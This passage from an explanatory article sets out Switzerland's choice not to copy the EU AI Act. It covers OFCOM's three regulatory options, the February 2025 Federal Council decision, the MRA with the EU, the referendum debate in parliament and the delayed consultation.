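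An AI chapter on the same model would let a Swiss body test the chairlift's camera against the AI Act itself, without Switzerland having to write equivalent rules. The company might still need its representative and the importer's address, so the chapter would not achieve the full removal of barriers that the Bundesamt für Justiz had in mind. The EU would also have to agree, and it may have little interest in granting another exception. The package keeps the existing exception for prepackages but is based on equivalence.

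In a joint declaration of June 2025, Switzerland and the EU agreed that, until the package takes effect, they would cooperate closely and discuss how they apply the MRA, with the needs of companies in mind. The declaration does not guarantee that the EU will update any particular chapter.

### Parliament and the referendum

Both chambers of the Swiss parliament must approve the package. The Council of States, the upper house, voted for it in principle by 29 to 15 in September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). It then spent much of its debate on how the public should vote.

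Under an optional referendum, which the Federal Council prefers, a vote is held only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request one within 100 days, and a simple majority of votes decides. Under a mandatory referendum, the vote is automatic and the package also needs a majority of the cantons. This makes approval considerably harder, because a small rural canton counts as much as Zurich. In 1992, voters narrowly rejected membership of the European Economic Area, and a clear majority of cantons voted against it.

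According to Le News' *Switzerland's upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026), the Council of States chose the higher hurdle, backing both a clause to that effect in the legislation and a separate constitutional amendment. It also tightened the immigration rules, and the Federal Council considers one of those changes incompatible with the agreement on free movement. None of these changes concerns the MRA, but they could delay it or cause it to fail along with the rest of the EU deal.

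Two committees of the National Council, the lower house, disagree about which kind of referendum the EU package should face. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that the committee for political institutions recommended a mandatory referendum by 14 votes to 11, and that two days later the foreign affairs committee recommended an optional one by 15 to 10. The foreign affairs committee also voted 15 to 9, with one abstention, to approve the part of the package meant to stabilise relations with the EU, which includes the MRA. The chamber set aside six days for the debate in its winter session, which ends on 18 December. Early in the debate it agreed to discuss the central decree in detail, which Hagen (2026), in *Nationalrat tritt auf Diskussion über neue bilaterale Verträge mit der EU ein*, describes as a first hurdle. If the National Council decides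 differently from the Council of States on the referendum, the two chambers will have to resolve the difference before any public vote.

In early 2025, OFCOM assumed that the package could enter into force in 2028 at the earliest, at least several months after the AI Act's product duties were originally due to start. The Omnibus postponed those duties by a year, so the package could now be in force when they start. That alone would not help the chairlift company. Under the MRA's usual method, the EU would need equivalent Swiss AI rules to recognise, and the Federal Council has decided not to model Swiss law on the Act.

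## Why Switzerland chose not to copy the Act

In 2019, a government working group found Swiss law sufficient in principle to deal with AI. In November 2023, the Federal Council ordered the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the foreign ministry to start from existing Swiss law and find ways of regulating AI that were "compatible" with both the AI Act and the AI Convention. The order left the outcome open. In February 2025, OFCOM concluded that existing rules could not satisfactorily achieve the government's aims for AI regulation. It set out three possible approaches, only one of which resembled the Act.

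### What "compatible" can mean

The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and they would require very different amounts of legislation.

Swiss and EU rules are compatible in the weakest sense if a company can obey both. Switzerland could achieve this without any AI law. It would fail if, for instance, it made companies delete system logs after one month, because the Act requires them to keep those logs for at least six months. A Swiss statute on technical barriers to trade already requires the authorities to align technical rules with those of the country's most important trading partners.

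A stricter meaning is the equivalence that mutual recognition under the MRA requires. Swiss product rules must achieve the same result as the Act's, but they need not use the same wording.

In the strictest sense, "compatible" means that Swiss law would be nearly identical to the Act. OFCOM uses the word this way in describing its most far-reaching option, under which Swiss risk levels and bans would have to mirror the Act's "if compatibility and interoperability are to be achieved". If the Federal Council had meant this in 2023, it would have settled most of the answer in advance, which is hard to reconcile with an open mandate. The weakest sense fits the mandate better, and it is the only one the government's later decision meets.

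### The three options

Under the first option, each federal office would keep adapting the laws in its own field, such as energy or finance. Switzerland would not ratify the Convention, and nobody would coordinate the work across sectors.

The second option is to ratify the Convention, and OFCOM outlined a minimal and a fuller way to do this. In the minimal version, most duties would fall on the state. Public bodies might have to list their AI systems in a public register, and only they and a limited group of companies would have to assess the systems' risks and impacts. Data protection law already requires companies and authorities to inform people about fully automated decisions, and parliament could extend this to partly automated ones. Supervisors could investigate but would have no new powers to issue orders or impose penalties.

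In the fuller version, companies would have duties about as extensive as those of public bodies, possibly including registration, and supervisors could impose sanctions. Parliament might also strengthen protection against discrimination by private companies, which Swiss law covers only in part.

The third option adds a comprehensive product law modelled on the Act, with the same risk levels and similar duties for providers and deployers. OFCOM expected this to give Switzerland nearly as much AI regulation as an EU member state.

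OFCOM assessed the options against three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a location for innovation, protecting fundamental rights and increasing public trust in AI. It did not grade the options, so the following is a rough summary of its comments.

| Option | Innovation | Fundamental rights | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rules only | Plenty of leeway for business; legal certainty only within sectors | Protection may be late or incomplete | Suffers from inconsistent rules on transparency |
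| Convention, minimal | Flexible rules for companies | Bare essentials, mainly against the state | Some gain from ratification and coordination |
| Convention, fuller | More requirements for companies | Broader, with duties for private companies too | Stronger gain from effective supervision |
| Convention plus product rules | Easier access to the EU if the MRA changes; heavy duties and import barriers | The Convention's protection, plus the Act's indirect protection | Depends on the rules staying clear |

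OFCOM counts economic freedom among the fundamental rights, so a heavy obligation on companies can weigh against an option under two of the three aims. Even so, OFCOM expected the first option to have difficulty meeting the aims. It came no closer than this to rejecting any of the three options in the overview.

That left Switzerland to choose whether to ratify the Convention with or without product rules. Because the Act protects fundamental rights only indirectly, product rules would mainly improve access to the EU market. Whether to copy the Act was therefore largely an economic question.

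### The arguments for and against copying

A Swiss copy of the Act would impose its duties on companies that never sell abroad. A Swiss employer that uses AI to filter applications for a post in Bern is probably outside the Act today, but a copy would cover both the employer and the developer of its software. OFCOM could not estimate how many Swiss AI products stay in the country, so it is unclear how strong this objection is. A developer that later found customers in the EU would already have met most of the requirements. The objection also covers only the effects on companies. Without a Swiss equivalent, an applicant in Bern lacks protection that an applicant in Munich will have from December 2027. OFCOM itself saw a need for legislation on some aspects of AI in employment.

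Copying the Act could also hinder imports. A supplier in Singapore that sells credit-scoring software to a Swiss bank but has no customers in the EU would have to prepare all the Act's documentation for one small market, or leave that market. OFCOM expected new trade barriers of this kind with countries that do not adapt their laws to the Act. But most large American suppliers also sell in the EU and will need the documentation anyway. If Switzerland accepted their EU paperwork, the barrier would affect only suppliers that do not sell in the EU.

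The strongest objection to copying the Act is that it would not make exporting easier without a change to the MRA, which was not achievable in February 2025. This is a good reason to wait, but a weaker reason never to copy the Act, because extending the MRA would normally require equivalent Swiss rules. The objection also leaves open whether Switzerland should adopt only the Act's product requirements.

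Many in business also wanted to wait and see how EU member states would apply the Act. They were right to wait, because the Digital Omnibus has since changed it. A Swiss copy drafted in early 2025 would have had the wrong dates for high-risk systems, the wrong category for machinery and an outdated definition of a safety component, probably before parliament had voted on it. OFCOM had also considered whether Switzerland should adopt a planned EU directive on AI liability, but called the directive's future uncertain. In the week OFCOM submitted its overview, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. The case for waiting will weaken as EU practice settles, and the Commission's guidelines have already answered some early questions.

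Exporters, however, have to comply with the Act whatever Swiss law requires. Burkhalter, in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a Bern University of Applied Sciences publication, advises readers to take the Act's effects into account. OFCOM inferred that companies already subject to the Act would probably have no additional costs under the third option. This counters the complaint that copying the Act would raise exporters' costs, but it also means that copying would change little for them until the MRA changed.

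Copying the Act would give a company with customers in Zurich and Munich some legal certainty, as supporters of a common rulebook can argue, but less than a single law would. The company would still face two laws with similar wording, and Swiss courts could interpret theirs differently from the Court of Justice of the EU. The Swiss parliament would also have to follow every EU amendment to keep the two laws aligned.

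Companies also told OFCOM that they did not want a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that contradict the EU's, differ from them or go further. Switzerland could avoid one either by copying the Act exactly or by passing no AI law for companies, so this wish is not an argument for or against copying. It may be harder to meet when Switzerland implements the Convention. For example, requiring companies to register AI systems that the Act exempts from registration would be a Swiss finish.

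### How good the evidence was

OFCOM compared 20 countries on six continents and found no approach that clearly prevailed. Brazil and Canada were drafting laws that drew on the EU's risk levels, the United Kingdom and Israel preferred sector rules, and Japan and Singapore relied on voluntary guidelines for companies. Six of the 20 countries are EU members and share the AI Act, so the comparison covers 15 approaches. It also became outdated quickly. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, before OFCOM had submitted the overview. Whichever option Switzerland chose, other countries would have been taking a similar approach, but the comparison could not show which approach works because very few countries had binding AI rules in force.

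OFCOM surveyed 66 federal agencies and received 41 replies. Most respondents considered a purely sectoral approach insufficient, and 80% thought that an overarching approach "does not seem out of place". That is lukewarm wording, and the 80% amounts to about 33 agencies, or half of those surveyed. The agencies argued that common requirements would prevent conflicting rules, save staff and expertise, and keep some sectors from falling behind others. OFCOM's separate sectoral analysis supports this reasoning. It found that sectors face similar problems with transparency, data protection and discrimination, though they weight them differently.

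All this is reasonable evidence against the first option, but not for the Act. Like the Act, the Convention applies across sectors, so an agency that wanted common rules could have been satisfied with the second option.

OFCOM had the least evidence on the economic question. It sent companies a questionnaire about the Act's effects but received very few replies, probably because the Act was too new for them to have any experience of it. It learned more from meetings with business, academia and civil society, where participants were generally sceptical of adopting the Act in full but did not all agree. Such meetings tend to attract people who already have a position. For market size, OFCOM cited commercial estimates for the EU, the United States and China because it had no reliable figures for Switzerland.

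It had no Swiss cost estimate either, and cited the EU's impact assessment of April 2021 for reference. That study estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of the investment in a high-risk system, and that checking compliance would cost a further 2–5%. On these figures, if a company in Lucerne invested €1 million in recruitment software that it sold only to Swiss employers, a Swiss copy of the Act would cost it up to €50,000 for meeting the requirements and between €20,000 and €50,000 for checking compliance, or at most €100,000 in total. A Zurich competitor that also sells in Germany will have these costs even without a Swiss copy, while the maker of a spam filter, which is not high-risk, would have none.

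The percentages probably don't hold for small companies, because a technical file doesn't cost a tenth as much when the investment is a tenth the size. They also rest on the Commission's first draft of the Act, which legislators changed considerably over the next three years. The study's total for the whole EU, €100 million to €500 million by 2025, is even less useful, because the high-risk duties that cause most of the cost had not begun by then. Nobody could work out a Swiss total, because the additional cost would fall on companies that sell only in Switzerland, and OFCOM did not know how many there were.

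### The decision of 12 February 2025

The overview recommends none of the three options. It ends by calling on the Federal Council to decide, which the Council did on the day it received the document.

According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the decision, Switzerland will incorporate the Convention into its law. Any necessary amendments should be sector-specific where possible, and general rules should cover only central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Voluntary measures such as industry agreements should supplement the law. This approach comes closest to the minimal version of the second option, though the government left room to go further in the details.

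The Federal Council based its approach on the overview's three aims. It also wanted a mix of binding and voluntary measures that would increase legal certainty while allowing for AI's rapid development. OFCOM gives no reason specifically against copying the Act. The overview's arguments about domestic companies, imports and the MRA explain the choice well, but it is an inference that they persuaded the government.

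The decision also used "compatible" more loosely than the mandate, which had referred to the AI Act by name. After the decision, the departments had to consider whether the Swiss approach was compatible with the approaches of Switzerland's "main trading partners", and only in the plan for voluntary measures. The EU is the largest of these partners, but the phrase also covers countries without an AI Act.

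### Business, campaigners and parliament

The umbrella organisation of Swiss business, economiesuisse, had already rejected a law on the EU model and welcomed the government's decision. It argued that many Swiss laws were "AI-ready" and needed only selective improvements. In a later statement, it called the government's reliance on principle-based law sensible. Its position does not represent every company, since OFCOM found no common view among businesses.

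AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, had pressed for more regulation. In 2024 it published a broad coalition's appeal, *Artificial intelligence can discriminate*, calling on the Federal Council to act. Discrimination is a different problem from market access, and the Act would address it indirectly. The fuller version of the second option would do so more directly, because it could give people new rights against private companies.

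Members of parliament have wanted clearer rules for some time. In 2023, Marcel Dobler submitted a postulate (a request for the government to examine an issue) that called for clarity about the legal position of AI and for the promotion of innovation. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that just under 30 of the 246 members formed a cross-party group on AI in October 2026. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants good conditions for innovation and clear limits where necessary. The software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI sponsor the group.

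By then, much of the political debate had moved from the AI Act to global rules for the most powerful models, because Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Federal Councillor responsible for OFCOM, supported international regulation in July 2026 but wanted it as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that National Council members from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks.

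Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, submitted a motion with 14 co-signatories asking the government to use the AI summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks. The Federal Council shared part of the concern but opposed the motion (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Andrey (2026), another National Council member, also demands results from the summit in the column *Parldigi direkt* and argues for innovation through trust. A treaty on severe risks would not help a chairlift manufacturer that needs an assessment, so even politicians who want stricter AI rules are not necessarily asking for a Swiss version of the Act.

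### The interim report and the delayed consultation

The Federal Council had given the justice department until the end of 2026 to draft the legal amendments for consultation, the stage at which cantons, parties and associations comment on a bill before it goes to parliament. The draft was to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision in particular. Rösti's department had the same deadline to draw up the plan for voluntary measures.

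On 28 October 2026 the government took note of the progress so far. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes the same two levels as in 2025: binding law, and guidelines and voluntary commitments. OFCOM published two documents that day, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). One is a report on current and planned measures in individual sectors, based on surveys of all federal offices. The other is a guide to writing an AI code, which OFCOM intends for associations and companies that want to adopt voluntary measures.

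The consultation on the binding part will begin in spring 2027, a few months later than planned. Swiss IT Magazine mentions neither the AI Act nor the MRA in its account of the two documents, and reports no change to the course set in 2025. A voluntary code could help a Swiss company organise its use of AI but could not replace the conformity assessment the Act requires.

After the consultation, the Federal Council has to send a bill to parliament, and voters can then demand a referendum on ratification. Swiss companies that supply recruitment or credit-scoring software to the EU will therefore probably have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, which apply from 2 December 2027, before they know the final Swiss rules.
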